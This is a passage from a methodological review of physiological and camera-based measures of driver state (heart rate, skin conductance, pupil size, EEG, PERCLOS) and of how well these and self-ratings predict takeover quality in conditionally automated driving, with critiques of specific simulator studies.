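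Drivers may still be aroused after a takeover, even when the car's motion looks normal. An experiment with several takeovers should leave well over a minute between them, or the response to one will become part of the baseline for the next.

### How long a recording heart rate variability needs

Measuring heart rate variability requires a much longer recording than a takeover allows. At 75 beats per minute, a 7-second time budget contains only eight or nine beats. Much of the variation follows breathing, and 7 seconds covers one or two breaths.

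A change in heart rate can also be mistaken for variability. If the heart speeds up from 75 to 90 beats per minute during those seconds, the intervals shrink from 800 to 667 milliseconds. Nine intervals that shrink evenly between these values have an SDNN of about 46 milliseconds, more than three times the SDNN of the steady heartbeat in the earlier example. The usual interpretation of high variability as a sign of calm would then be wrong, because the driver's heart has just sped up.

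Five minutes is the usual recommendation for short recordings of heart rate variability, but driving researchers often use less. Du and colleagues used the 90 seconds of the memory task, and Meteier and colleagues calculated indicators over windows of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Meteier and colleagues also provide indicators from the 120 seconds before the takeover request, which is a sensible period for heart rate variability. Their indicators from the few seconds around the takeover are better suited to signals that respond quickly.

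A team can use heart rate variability to compare a film with an email task before the takeover request, but not to compare two warning sounds during the takeover. It should keep the recordings equally long, because SDNN tends to grow with recording length.

### Which signals respond to stress in other studies

Kerautret and colleagues pooled 26 papers that compared more stressful with less stressful driving. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples.

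| Indicator | Studies | Drivers | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 25 | 501 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
| Skin conductance | 7 | 187 | 0.96 | −0.05 to 1.98 |
| SDNN | 6 | 95 | −0.19 | −0.47 to 0.10 |
| RMSSD | 6 | 101 | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.22 |

Heart rate is the safest choice on this evidence. Skin conductance had a larger average effect, but results varied so much between studies that the true average could be anywhere from zero to very large. The two measures of heart rate variability showed no clear response, but each was tested on about 100 drivers, so a modest response could have gone unnoticed.

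Nearly all of this evidence comes from manual driving. Only three of the heart rate studies, with 44 drivers in total, involved automated driving, and their average effect of 0.09 was not statistically significant. Kerautret and colleagues suggest that automation may make the same events less stressful, or that heart rate may not be a suitable measure in automated driving, but three small studies are not enough to settle this.

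Azimi and colleagues found the opposite of the usual result. While the car drove itself, drivers did a memory task, had a conversation or did nothing extra. They had about 4.9 skin conductance responses per drive without a task, 1.9 fewer with conversation and 2.9 fewer with the memory task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself arousing, while a task gives people something to concentrate on.

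The recordings without a task may have been longer, in which case they would contain more responses even if the drivers were no more aroused. The number of responses per minute did not differ significantly between the tasks, and neither did the background level or the size of the responses.

Azimi and colleagues also found that the type of hazard strongly affected driving but not skin conductance. Manoeuvres lasted about 15 seconds when a pedestrian stepped into the road and 9 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. However, the skin conductance indicators were recorded during the automated drive before the takeover, when drivers did not yet know which hazard was coming.

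Agrawal and Peeta (2021) found a more encouraging result in *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, a simulator study with 134 people. Drivers whose heart rate rose more after the warning did worse on an index of takeover performance that combined several driving measures. Heart rate before the warning, heart rate variability and the share of attention on the road showed no significant effect.

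A heart rate that rises after the warning cannot predict the takeover, because the takeover is already under way. Stress may have made people drive worse, but a badly handled takeover can also make the heart beat faster. To use heart rate as an early sign of trouble, researchers would need to measure it before the warning, and that measurement showed no effect here.

### Movement and real roads

Wrist sensors record poorly during the movements of a takeover. Gruden and colleagues lost many heart rate samples as drivers reached for the wheel. Judging from the statistics they report, their heart rate comparison used only about 40 of the 704 takeovers with two-second windows, and about 100 with five-second windows. With so little data, heart rate may seem to have settled only because the test could not distinguish a remaining change from noise. Azimi and colleagues lost four of their 38 participants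 because the wrist device did not record.

Real roads add vibration, changing temperature and traffic that the experimenter cannot control, but body signals can still work there. Du and colleagues cite an on-road study by Mehler and colleagues in which 108 people did a spoken memory task while driving manually. Both heart rate and skin conductance rose with mental demand.

In the analysis by Kerautret and colleagues, the average effect of stress on heart rate was about the same in real cars (0.37) as in simulators (0.41). But the true effects varied about twice as much between the real-car studies as between the simulator studies. Movement may be one cause, though the studies also used different stressful situations.

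A team recording heart rate during takeovers should prefer chest electrodes to a wristband. It should also film the driver's hands to check whether sudden changes in the signal coincide with grabbing the wheel. A few practice takeovers with no hazard ahead would show how much of the response comes from moving and from the alert.

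## Blinks, pupils, brain signals and drowsiness

A dashboard camera can record blinks, pupil size and eyelid closure without touching the driver, which avoids the slipping wristbands and loose electrodes that spoil heart and skin recordings. Brain sensors have to touch the head, but they record activity from the brain itself.

### Blinks

People at rest blink about 15 to 20 times a minute. They blink less when they have to watch something closely, and often more when they talk. A falling blink rate therefore indicates visual demand, not workload in general. A driver absorbed in a phone call, for example, may blink more than one doing nothing.

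Drivers blink about twice in a 7-second time budget, so one blink more or less changes the rate by half. Du and colleagues found fewer blinks with a shorter time budget, but the effect was tiny across 683 takeovers. Blink rate is more useful in the minutes before the takeover request.

Even then, blink rate is a noisy measure. In an experiment from Radlmayr's (2020) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 53 people searched for symbols on a screen, did a memory task or sorted shapes by touch while the car drove itself. Blink rate differed between the tasks, but also between the two takeover situations. Radlmayr thinks the most likely reason is large differences between individuals. Subtracting each driver's baseline, as with heart rate, removes some of that variation.

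### Pupil size and its distortions

The pupil widens when people think hard, usually by less than half a millimetre. Its diameter also varies with light, from about 8 mm in the dark to 2 mm in bright sun, so a passing cloud can hide the effect of mental effort.

Takeovers make it harder to judge mental effort from pupil size, because a driver who was watching a film looks up at the moment when effort should rise. If the road is brighter than the screen, the pupil shrinks. At night it may widen, which can be mistaken for effort. Pupils also widen when people shift focus from a near object to a distant one.

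Gaze angle also causes errors in measured pupil size. A camera viewing the eye from the side records the round pupil as an ellipse whose width shrinks with the cosine of the angle. At 30 degrees, a 4 mm pupil appears about 3.5 mm wide, an error as large as the effect of hard thinking.

Researchers can largely correct for the viewing angle by measuring the long axis of the pupil's elliptical image, which hardly changes. To correct for light, they can show each driver several brightness levels without a task, fit a curve and subtract the pupil size it predicts. The Index of Cognitive Activity instead counts small, abrupt widenings of the pupil, on the assumption that light causes a different pattern. Studies have found mixed results on how well it works. Researchers can also have drivers look up from the film at a tone when there is nothing to take over, then subtract that pupil response from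 the one in real takeovers.

These corrections are practical in a simulator, where the experimenter controls the brightness of the road and the screen. In a moving car, shadows, tunnels and headlights keep changing the light, and the amount reaching the eye depends on where the driver looks. Cameras also make errors on simpler tasks on the road. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 85 studies, describes an infrared system that identified which area a driver was looking at with 73.1% to 83.1% accuracy, depending on the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses. Measuring pupil changes of a fraction of a millimetre is harder, so pupil size is best kept for the simulator.

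Even a perfectly corrected pupil measurement would not show which state the driver is in. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* (2021) lists pupil diameter as an indicator of drowsiness, workload, distraction, emotion and the influence of alcohol or drugs.

### What brain recordings pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the tiny voltages that appear on the scalp when large groups of brain cells are active at the same time. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, of each.

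| Band | Frequency | Usual change with more mental work | Usual change with drowsiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4 to 8 Hz | Rises, mainly at the front of the head | Rises over much of the head |
| Alpha | 8 to 13 Hz | Falls, mainly at the back | Rises while the eyes are open |
| Beta | 13 to 30 Hz | Often rises | Falls |

Theta power can rise because a driver is working hard or falling asleep, so researchers need alpha power and the position on the head where theta rises to tell which it is.

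Most tests of EEG as a workload measure come from laboratories and simulators. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* describes several flight simulator studies. In one study of six military pilots, theta power was a key feature for telling high from low workload, and the classifiers worked best on EEG corrected for each pilot's baseline. Another model reached 82.6% accuracy on pilots who were not in its training data. A third distinguished fatigue, high workload, distraction and a normal state with 75% accuracy, but used data from only seven pilots.

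Movement is the main obstacle to measuring brain signals in a takeover. A blink or a glance at the mirror produces a voltage several times larger than the brain's, at low frequencies that can spill into the theta band. Tense neck and jaw muscles add noise to the beta band. A driver who looks up, checks the mirror and grabs the wheel may therefore seem to have more theta and beta power, the usual signs of workload, even if brain activity hasn't changed.

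The common remedy is independent component analysis, which separates the recording into sources so that researchers can delete those that look like eye or muscle activity. It needs several minutes of data and can find no more sources than there are electrodes, which is a drawback for small sensors. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) compared alpha, beta and theta power in partly automated and manual driving over two simulated one-hour drives. Its 28 participants wore both a standard 24-channel cap and a new 10-channel sensor that is easier to put on. Long, quiet drives like these suit EEG much better than the seconds after a takeover request.

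Functional near-infrared spectroscopy measures blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain. A lamp on the forehead shines near-infrared light into the head, and a detector about 3 cm away measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. Oxygen in the frontal cortex usually rises with mental work.

Muscle voltages do not disturb functional near-infrared spectroscopy, but a sudden head movement can shift the sensor and cause a spike in the signal. Blood flow in the scalp also changes with heart rate and posture. An extra detector less than a centimetre from the lamp picks up mostly this scalp blood flow, so researchers can subtract its signal. But blood oxygen still peaks about five or six seconds after the brain activity, and by then most drivers have already steered or braked.

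*Survey and Synthesis* concluded in 2021 that there was not yet a non-invasive, reliable and inexpensive way to record brain activity in real driving. In a takeover study, brain signals are most useful for describing the automated phase in a simulator.

### Drowsiness before the request

Drowsiness matters before the takeover request, because a time budget of five to ten seconds is too short to wake a sleeping driver safely. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is the usual way to ask about it. People rate their sleepiness, typically over the previous five minutes, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). At 7 they feel sleepy but can stay awake without effort. Many researchers count 7 or more as drowsy, while the European Union's rules for drowsiness warnings in new cars use 8.

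The main camera measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are nearly closed. Radlmayr counted the video frames in one minute in which the eyelids were at least 80% closed, relative to the driver's widest eye opening at the start of the drive. In one widely used scheme, a driver counts as alert below 7.5% and drowsy above 15%, and values in between are doubtful.

Gaps in eye tracking can move a driver's score across both thresholds. Suppose a driver's eyes are nearly closed for 6 seconds of a minute, or 10%, and the camera loses the eyes for 12 seconds, including 4 of those 6. If the software ignores the lost frames, it finds 2 seconds of closure in 48, or 4%, and the driver is classed as alert. If it counts them as closed, it finds 14 seconds in 60, or 23%, and the driver is classed as drowsy. Radlmayr reports that eye trackers typically follow the eyes only 70% to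 90% of the time, so a study should state how it handled the gaps.

Sleepiness ratings and eyelid closure agree better within one person than between people, as workload measures do. Some people feel very sleepy with their eyes open. A Level 3 driver may also close their eyes to rest, or look down at a phone, which lowers the eyelids. So no PERCLOS value corresponds to a 7 on the Karolinska scale for everyone. When ratings and eyelid closure disagree, trained observers can rate the driver's drowsiness from video as a third source of evidence.

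Asking people how sleepy they are can also wake them, because speaking breaks the monotony that made them drowsy. A driver who answers every five minutes may be more alert at the takeover than one who isn't asked. Researchers can instead ask once, after the takeover, how sleepy the driver was in the minutes before the request. But the takeover wakes people too, and they may have trouble remembering how they felt before it.

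*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* is a simulator experiment that combined electrodes with self-ratings. Participants wore EEG and eye electrodes, and the experimenters asked them to sleep or stay awake while the car drove itself. The takeover request came after 5 to 60 minutes, and participants rated their sleepiness after taking over. Electrodes are worth the trouble in this kind of study because they show whether someone is asleep, and asking would wake them.

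### How accurate is automatic detection?

Many researchers now train models to recognise a driver's state from these signals. The accuracies that Wu and colleagues collected look impressive:

| State | Signals | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Video | Not specified | 95.3% accuracy |
| Drowsiness | EEG, facial muscles, pulse, breathing and skin | Simulator | 98.6% accuracy |
| Drowsiness | Heart | Closed track | AUC of 0.78 to 1.00 for younger drivers, 0.86 to 0.94 for older ones |
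| Drowsiness | Temperature and seat pressure | Motorway | 83% |
| Mental engagement | EEG, heart and skin | Simulator, with new drivers | 82% accuracy |
| Workload | Heart, skin, video and traffic | Expressway | 97.8% accuracy |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen drowsy moment higher than a randomly chosen alert one. Guessing would give 0.5.

The tasks, drivers and definitions differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the sensors. The 82% is probably more informative than some of the higher numbers, because the researchers tested the model on people who were not in its training data. Only 12 of the 85 studies dealt directly with Level 3 driving, and most of the others used tasks that resemble it.

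Accuracy is also not very informative when a state is rare. If drivers are drowsy in 50 of 1,000 minutes, a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of both drowsy and alert minutes has the same accuracy but finds about 48 of the drowsy minutes and raises about 48 false alarms. AUC and sensitivity (the share of drowsy minutes found) would distinguish the two detectors, but only 9 of the 85 studies reported AUC and 24 reported sensitivity.

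A model is also limited by the quality of the labels it learned from. Wu and colleagues saw a high risk of bias in 22 studies because the definition of the true state was subjective or inconsistent. If the labels are people's own sleepiness ratings, 95% accuracy means that the model usually agrees with those ratings. In 37 studies the risk came from timing, for example when it was unclear whether the sensors were synchronised. Such timing problems are a serious weakness if the aim is to describe the last minute before a takeover request.

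### The Munich experiments

Radlmayr's thesis found in a fixed-base simulator that a driver's state before the takeover request mostly did not change the takeover. Better detection of that state would matter most if it did change the takeover.

| Experiment | Drivers | What Radlmayr varied | Change in the driver | Change in the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 5 or 30 minutes of automated driving | More eyelid closure, more shifting in the seat | None |
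| 2 | 53 | Visual, memory or touch task | Different blink rate and spread of gaze | None |
| 3 | 57 | A game in the head-up display with a clear view or in fog, or no game | Better situation awareness without the game | Harder braking after fog |
| 4 | 40 | A display explaining the reason for the request | More time looking at the road, better ratings | None |

Radlmayr attributed the harder braking in the third experiment to drivers' shock at the fog clearing just before the takeover request. Only the first three experiments tested the effect of drivers' state before the request, because the fourth changed the information they received instead.

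In the first experiment, 39 people used the automation, with or without other traffic, and 18 drove manually for comparison. The automated groups had nothing to do while the automation drove. Each person encountered a crash site, a construction site and a motorway junction once, with a 7-second time budget at 120 km/h. Two of the three takeovers followed 5 minutes of automated driving, and the third followed 30 minutes.

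| Measure | First 5-minute drive | 30-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| PERCLOS, no traffic | 4.5% | 14.9% |
| PERCLOS, with traffic | 6.8% | 14.1% |
| Blinks per minute, no traffic | 18 | 15 |
| Blinks per minute, with traffic | 14 | 13 |
| Takeover time, no traffic | 1.76 s | 2.23 s |
| Takeover time, with traffic | 2.00 s | 1.93 s |

Only the change in PERCLOS was statistically significant, and just barely. Drivers also shifted more in their seats after 30 minutes, but Radlmayr suspects this reflects discomfort rather than drowsiness.

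Weak indicators could explain part of the result. A storage error corrupted the eyelid data, and Radlmayr had to reconstruct the values from new measurements. The drivers also differed widely. After 30 minutes the standard deviation of PERCLOS was 25 to 28 percentage points, so a few people must have had their eyes closed for much of the last minute while most were still fairly alert. Even if those few took over badly, the group average would hardly change.

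Most drivers, then, were mildly drowsy. Radlmayr suggests waiting until each driver reaches a set level of drowsiness before issuing the takeover request. Earlier studies that did this found no consistent change in takeover time and contradictory results for takeover quality. In other studies, which issued the request after a fixed time, drowsier drivers sometimes steered more abruptly or braked to a full stop more often.

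Radlmayr's explanation is that the takeover request rouses drivers, who then compensate for their drowsiness before acting. This fits de Waard and Lewis-Evans's point that tired people try harder, but drivers in the experiment were not asked about effort.

The experiment could also have missed a real delay. In the group without traffic, takeover time rose by 0.47 seconds after the long drive, and a car at 120 km/h travels 16 metres in that time. Takeover times varied by about a second between drivers, and the type of situation changed the average by more than a second, so a delay of half a second could easily go unnoticed. But the group with traffic showed no such rise, which is a reason not to give the 0.47-second rise much weight.

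One indicator did matter when Radlmayr pooled the first two experiments in a statistical model. Drivers who had spent more of the last minute looking at the road took over sooner and had a longer minimum time to collision. The effect was small compared with that of the situation, but the thesis does not show that the driver's state is irrelevant.

The third experiment offers the best evidence for compensation. Drivers who had been playing the game did worse on SAGAT questions about their surroundings, but they took over as well as drivers who had been free to watch the road. They seem to have caught up after the takeover request. However, the task was a lane change at a construction site with no other traffic, so drivers needed to know little about their surroundings. A lorry approaching in the next lane would have made the test harder.

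## Do the indicators track the quality of the takeover?

In Radlmayr's Munich experiments, drowsier or busier drivers mostly took over as well as the others. But those experiments compared group averages, which can hide a link between a driver's state and what happens in a particular takeover. Two simulator experiments from 2025 tested for that link by measuring several driver states in hundreds of takeovers.

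### Predicting takeovers from awareness and spare capacity

One study comes from the group whose review sorted human-related indicators into four categories. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers take over nine times each on a simulated two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit and 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre. Until the request to take over, drivers did an easy, medium or hard memory task, pressing a button when a blue box appeared in a position they had to remember. Then, 7 seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead, three beeps and a text message told them to take over, and they had to change lanes to get past.

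The researchers discarded 16 takeovers because the driver took over too early or forgot to press the takeover button, and 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment, which left 466. Drivers wore glasses that recorded their gaze, and after each takeover they rated their situation awareness, their spare capacity (capability minus task demand) and how the takeover had gone.

The researchers then used XGBoost, a decision-tree model similar to LightGBM, to predict ten outcomes. The basic model used only driver characteristics, such as age, annual mileage, driving style and trust in the automation. Other versions also used the data on awareness, spare capacity or both. The table shows how much each addition reduced the basic model's typical error ("n.s." means the change was not statistically significant).

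| Outcome | Adding awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (n.s.) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (n.s.) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Driver's rating of whether there was enough time | 0.3% (n.s.) | 3.9% (n.s.) |
| Driver's rating of the risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Driver's satisfaction with their performance | 16.3% | 37.1% |
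| Minimum time to collision | −0.8% (n.s.) | 3.0% (n.s.) |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (n.s.) | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7% (n.s.) | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (n.s.) | 13.1% |

Awareness was most useful for predicting drivers' quick first reactions, and spare capacity for predicting nearly everything that came later. Drivers with less spare capacity steered, accelerated and braked more abruptly. Adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve its predictions for any measure of takeover quality.

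These percentages are relative to the basic model's error, which was sometimes large. For satisfaction, the typical error fell from 1.04 to 0.66 points on a five-point scale, a real gain. For braking, it fell from 3.4 to 2.9 m/s². An error of that size could be the difference between a gentle stop and an emergency one, so a carmaker could not use the model to predict how hard a particular driver would brake.

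Neither addition improved the prediction of minimum time to collision. Liang and colleagues suggest that driver characteristics already contained the relevant information. But the basic model's typical error was about one second, which is large given that a minimum below 1 or 1.5 seconds counts as a near miss. It seems more likely that none of the models predicted it well. A driver can reach the same minimum by braking hard or by changing lanes early, so there may be no simple relation between the predictors and the minimum.

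### The ratings came after the takeover

Liang and colleagues conclude that more spare capacity generally leads to better takeovers. This is hard to establish because drivers rated their spare capacity after the takeover, when they already knew how it had gone.

The questions about spare capacity and performance also overlap. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, lists the eight statements that measured spare capacity. One was "I could change lanes fluently in this situation", and another said that the time left to take over was short. Drivers then rated their satisfaction with their performance. Someone who had just swerved around the crash would probably answer all three unfavourably. The 37% improvement may therefore show mainly that people answer several questions about the same ten seconds consistently.

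This is less of a problem for steering and braking, which the simulator recorded, but drivers who have just braked hard know it and may conclude that the task was too much for them. The gaze data also have a timing problem. The researchers used gaze in the 30 seconds before the request to measure awareness, and gaze between the request and the end of the lane change to measure spare capacity. The spare capacity data had an advantage because they came from the same manoeuvre that the model had to predict. For example, a driver who spends longer looking in the mirrors during a difficult lane change will often steer more sharply too.

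Traffic could also explain part of the result. None of the models included the number of other vehicles on the road, although drivers could see them. In the thesis, traffic density was the most important of 15 factors for predicting a driver's rated spare capacity. Adding spare capacity may therefore have given the models indirect information about traffic, which the car could measure with its own sensors. A fairer basic model would have included the traffic and the memory task.

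The data on driver characteristics also partly reflected hindsight, because drivers filled in the questionnaire after their ninth takeover and some of its statements were about the experiment itself, such as whether they had reacted quickly or had to slam on the brakes.

The models would probably make larger errors for drivers whose data they were not trained on. Liang and colleagues tested them by ten-fold cross-validation, in which a model is trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, with a different tenth held out each time. They do not mention keeping each driver's takeovers together, and for a related model the thesis describes a random split of single takeovers. With a random split, the model has usually been trained on six or seven other takeovers by the driver it is tested on. It can also identify that driver, because few people share the same age, annual mileage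 and driving style. Since this affects every version of the model, we can't tell whether it makes the gains in the table too large or too small.

Spare capacity may still matter. In 2021, Müller and colleagues measured it through performance on a non-driving task, without asking for an opinion on the takeover, and found that drivers with less spare capacity reacted more slowly. To test its link with takeover quality without the outcome influencing the measurement, researchers could measure responses to tones before the takeover request, or stop some takeovers after the driver's first input and ask for the ratings before anyone knows the outcome.

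### Why averages look better than single takeovers

The thesis also shows how strong a relation can look after averaging. Liang sorted 479 takeovers into bands by rated spare capacity and calculated the average takeover time in each band. The averages lay almost on a straight line:

takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

A driver whose capability rating matched the demand rating would need about 3.0 seconds, and one whose capability rating was two points higher than the demand rating would need about 2.4 seconds. The correlation between the band averages was −0.98, and the line accounted for 96% of their variance.

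For single takeovers, a model based only on the driver's spare capacity accounted for 13% of the variance in takeover time. Its typical error was 1.2 seconds, nearly twice the difference between those two drivers. Adding 13 driver characteristics raised the variance accounted for to only 14%, and a model with those characteristics alone accounted for 1%. The 96% applies to group averages, which smooth out the differences between individual takeovers. For a car that has to choose a time budget for one person, the 13% is the relevant figure.

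### Trust, workload and body signals

The other experiment tried to measure the driver's state before the takeover request. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues had 42 people take over 21 times each, always with 10 seconds' warning. The drivers had to leave the motorway, avoid an accident or slow down for fog. Beforehand they did a memory, arithmetic or direction-finding task, or had no extra task.

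Heart, breathing, skin conductance and eye data came from the two minutes before each takeover request. After each takeover, drivers filled in the NASA Task Load Index and a 12-item questionnaire on trust in automation, with questions such as whether the system is reliable or deceptive. The researchers reminded them to answer about the time before the takeover. They excluded 70 takeovers that lacked usable sensor data, leaving 812.

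Wang and colleagues analysed the results with a structural equation model, which combines related measurements into underlying quantities, such as "trust", and estimates how strongly these quantities are linked. Each link has a standardised path coefficient. A coefficient of 0.1 means that when one quantity is one standard deviation higher, the other tends to be 0.1 standard deviations higher, with the other linked quantities held constant.

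| Link | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust and takeover quality | 0.083 |
| Trust and takeover time | 0.137 |
| Workload and takeover time | 0.202 |
| Eye activity and trust | 0.29 |
| Skin conductance and trust | −0.12 |
| Heart rate variability and workload | −0.101 |
| Breathing and workload | 0.082 |
| Eye activity and workload | 0.08 |

Drivers who trusted the automation more took over slightly later but more smoothly. (The article reports the link between trust and takeover time in its results and conclusion, but one sentence of the discussion denies it.) Drivers with a higher workload also took over later. Neither workload nor takeover time had a significant link with takeover quality. No body signal had a significant direct link with quality or takeover time, and the signals were connected to them only through trust and workload.

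The links with quality are very weak. The coefficient of 0.083 between trust and quality corresponds to less than 1% of the variance in quality, if trust is unrelated to the other influences. With 812 takeovers, even a relation that small can be statistically significant. The link from eye activity to quality is the product of the two coefficients along the path, 0.29 and 0.083, which is 0.024. That is too weak for a carmaker to use as a warning of a bad takeover.

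Part of the weakness may come from how quality was measured. Wang and colleagues started with seven aspects of the car's motion and kept the three that varied together most closely: brake pedal depth, longitudinal acceleration and the largest distance from the centre of the lane. A takeover therefore scored well if it involved little braking and little sideways movement. But drivers leaving the motorway had to change lanes and slow to below 60 km/h, so a correct manoeuvre could score worse than a careless drive through fog. The model allowed for average differences between the three situations, but this does not make the score equally meaningful in each.

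The model also fitted the data less well than Wang and colleagues suggest. They call all their measures of fit acceptable, but the comparative fit index was 0.931, below the minimum of 0.95 in their table.

### What a path model cannot show about cause

Researchers choose the direction of the arrows in diagrams of such models, for example from skin conductance to trust and from trust to takeover quality. The data only measure how strongly these quantities vary together, so a model with some arrows reversed could fit about as well. Trust is more likely to change skin conductance than the other way round, since a driver who distrusts the car may be tense.

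The quality of the takeover could also have affected trust, because drivers answered the trust questionnaire afterwards and a smooth takeover may have improved their opinion of the car. Reminding them to think of the time before the request reduces this problem, but they still remember the takeover. An unmeasured factor could also affect both trust and quality. For example, a skilled and relaxed driver may trust the car and steer smoothly.

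The case for workload is somewhat better because the researchers varied it through the tasks they assigned, and the workload ratings rose with task difficulty. But the model used the ratings rather than the assigned tasks, so its results also reflect differences that nobody controlled.

Experiments that deliberately change trust give stronger evidence. In 2018, Körber, Baseler and Bengler introduced the same automation to people in ways that raised or lowered their trust. Higher trust went with a shorter minimum time to collision, so takeovers were less safe by that measure. A driver who reacts late but calmly could produce both this result and the smoother driving that Wang and colleagues found, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Still, a high trust score is no evidence of a good takeover. The questionnaire is more useful for finding out whether people rely on the car more than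 its abilities justify, or are too suspicious to use it.

### Drivers' own verdicts

No driver state has predicted takeover quality well, so researchers may prefer to have someone judge the whole takeover. The driver is the obvious person to ask because quality includes comfort, which only the driver can report, and asking takes seconds.

Liang and colleagues used three such questions. Drivers rated from 1 to 5 whether they were satisfied with their performance and whether they had worried about an accident. They also moved a slider from −10 to +10 to show how many seconds they would add to or take away from the time budget.

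Drivers' answers about satisfaction need careful interpretation, because satisfied drivers tended to look in the mirrors less, think highly of their own takeover skills and be more willing to take risks. Confident drivers may check less and not notice what they missed. Traffic could also explain the pattern, since about a third of the takeovers happened on an empty road, where a short glance was enough and the lane change was easy. In either case, a team that chose the warning sound with the most satisfied drivers might choose the one that led to the fewest mirror checks.

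Drivers' answers about the time budget depended mainly on the person. Gender had the most influence, followed by how patient drivers considered themselves. The same people should therefore rate both warning sounds, as with workload ratings.

Drivers' ratings of their own performance can also miss large differences in the driving. Azimi and colleagues found that, without a task beforehand, people braked at an average of about 3.3 m/s² for a pedestrian and 2.1 m/s² for a crashed car, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The memory task had no significant effect on average braking or on how long the manoeuvre took. After it, though, people rated their performance 1.8 points higher than the average of 6.1 without a task, and rated the mental demand lower, perhaps because a takeover feels easy after several minutes of remembering numbers.

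This makes the near-zero correlations that Du, Yang and Zhou found between self-ratings and body signals less surprising. Self-ratings are good evidence of how a takeover felt, but a team needs another source to judge whether it was safe.

### Trained raters and the TOC rating

Trained raters can judge a takeover from video using the take-over controllability (TOC) rating, a standard procedure that Naujoks and colleagues introduced in 2018. The raters watch recordings of the road and the driver, note errors on a prepared sheet, and then score the takeover from 1 to 10.

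| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect |
| 2 to 3 | Imprecise |
| 4 to 6 | Driving errors |
| 7 to 9 | Someone was in danger |
| 10 | The driver lost control of the situation |

The rating sheet covers braking, lane keeping and lane changes, as well as things the car's path cannot show, such as a missed mirror check or a startled face. A lane change without a mirror check scores 4 or worse even if the lane is empty, and 7 or worse if a lorry has to brake. The rating therefore depends partly on luck, but much less than minimum time to collision does.

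The score is only useful if raters agree, and simple percentages exaggerate agreement because they include agreement by chance. Suppose two raters decide for each takeover whether anyone was in danger, and each says yes in 10% of cases. If they answered at random in these proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by putting agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

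For the full ten-point score, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the takeovers rather than from the raters. Averaging the scores of several raters increases reliability. If one rater's reliability is 0.6, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75, so random error hides less of any real link between the score and an indicator. Agreement depends on the raters' training and on what the cameras show, so researchers have to measure it in each study.

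Raters should also not know which warning sound a driver heard, so someone has to remove the sound from the video. The steps on the scale are unequal. Going from 6 to 7 means someone was in danger, whereas going from 2 to 3 only means slightly rougher driving. The number of takeovers in each band is therefore more informative than an average such as 3.4.

Rating takeovers from video is slow because someone has to watch each one, usually more than once. For 50 drivers with eight takeovers each, two raters who each need five minutes per video would spend about 67 hours in total.

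### Combining everything into one score

Radlmayr and colleagues proposed the Take-Over Performance Score (TOPS) in 2018 because studies used so many different measures that their results were hard to compare. It combines measures of how the driver controlled the car, processed the situation mentally, and experienced the takeover.

It is hard to decide how much each part of a combined score should count. Suppose a team rates each of the three parts from 0 to 1 and takes the average. A driver with 0.9 for control, 0.2 for mental processing and 0.7 for experience gets 0.6, the same as a driver with 0.6 for all three. Yet the first driver controlled the car well but hardly understood the traffic, and might have hit a lorry if there had been one. If control counted for half and the other parts for a quarter each, the first driver would score higher, at about 0.68.

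Deriving the weights from the data does not solve this. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the statistical analysis selected measures that varied together and so dropped steering and lateral acceleration. Measures that vary together are not necessarily the ones that matter most for safety. A team that uses a combined score should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results, and report the individual measures as well as the total.

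### Can a model predict a bad takeover?

If a car could predict a poor takeover, it could request the takeover earlier or slow down first. Most attempts at prediction combine several indicators in a machine-learning model. These predictions are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common outcome.

In a separate 2020 paper, Du, Zhou and colleagues predicted whether a takeover would be good or bad from heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and facts about the situation, such as traffic density. Their best model used data from a 3-second window and was right 84.3% of the time, but its F1 score was only 64%. An F1 score for bad takeovers combines the share of them that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If the 64% refers to bad takeovers, and the model made as many false alarms as misses, about 22% of the takeovers were bad. Always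 predicting a good takeover would then have been right 78% of the time, about six percentage points less often than the model.

Liang reports that DeepTake, a neural network that Pakdamanian and colleagues presented in 2021, sorted takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds with 93% accuracy. For takeover quality, it reached 83%. Sorting times into such wide classes is much easier than predicting the time itself, since 3.1 and 6.9 seconds fall in the same class. Very few takeovers last longer than 7 seconds, so the classes were probably also unequal in size, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

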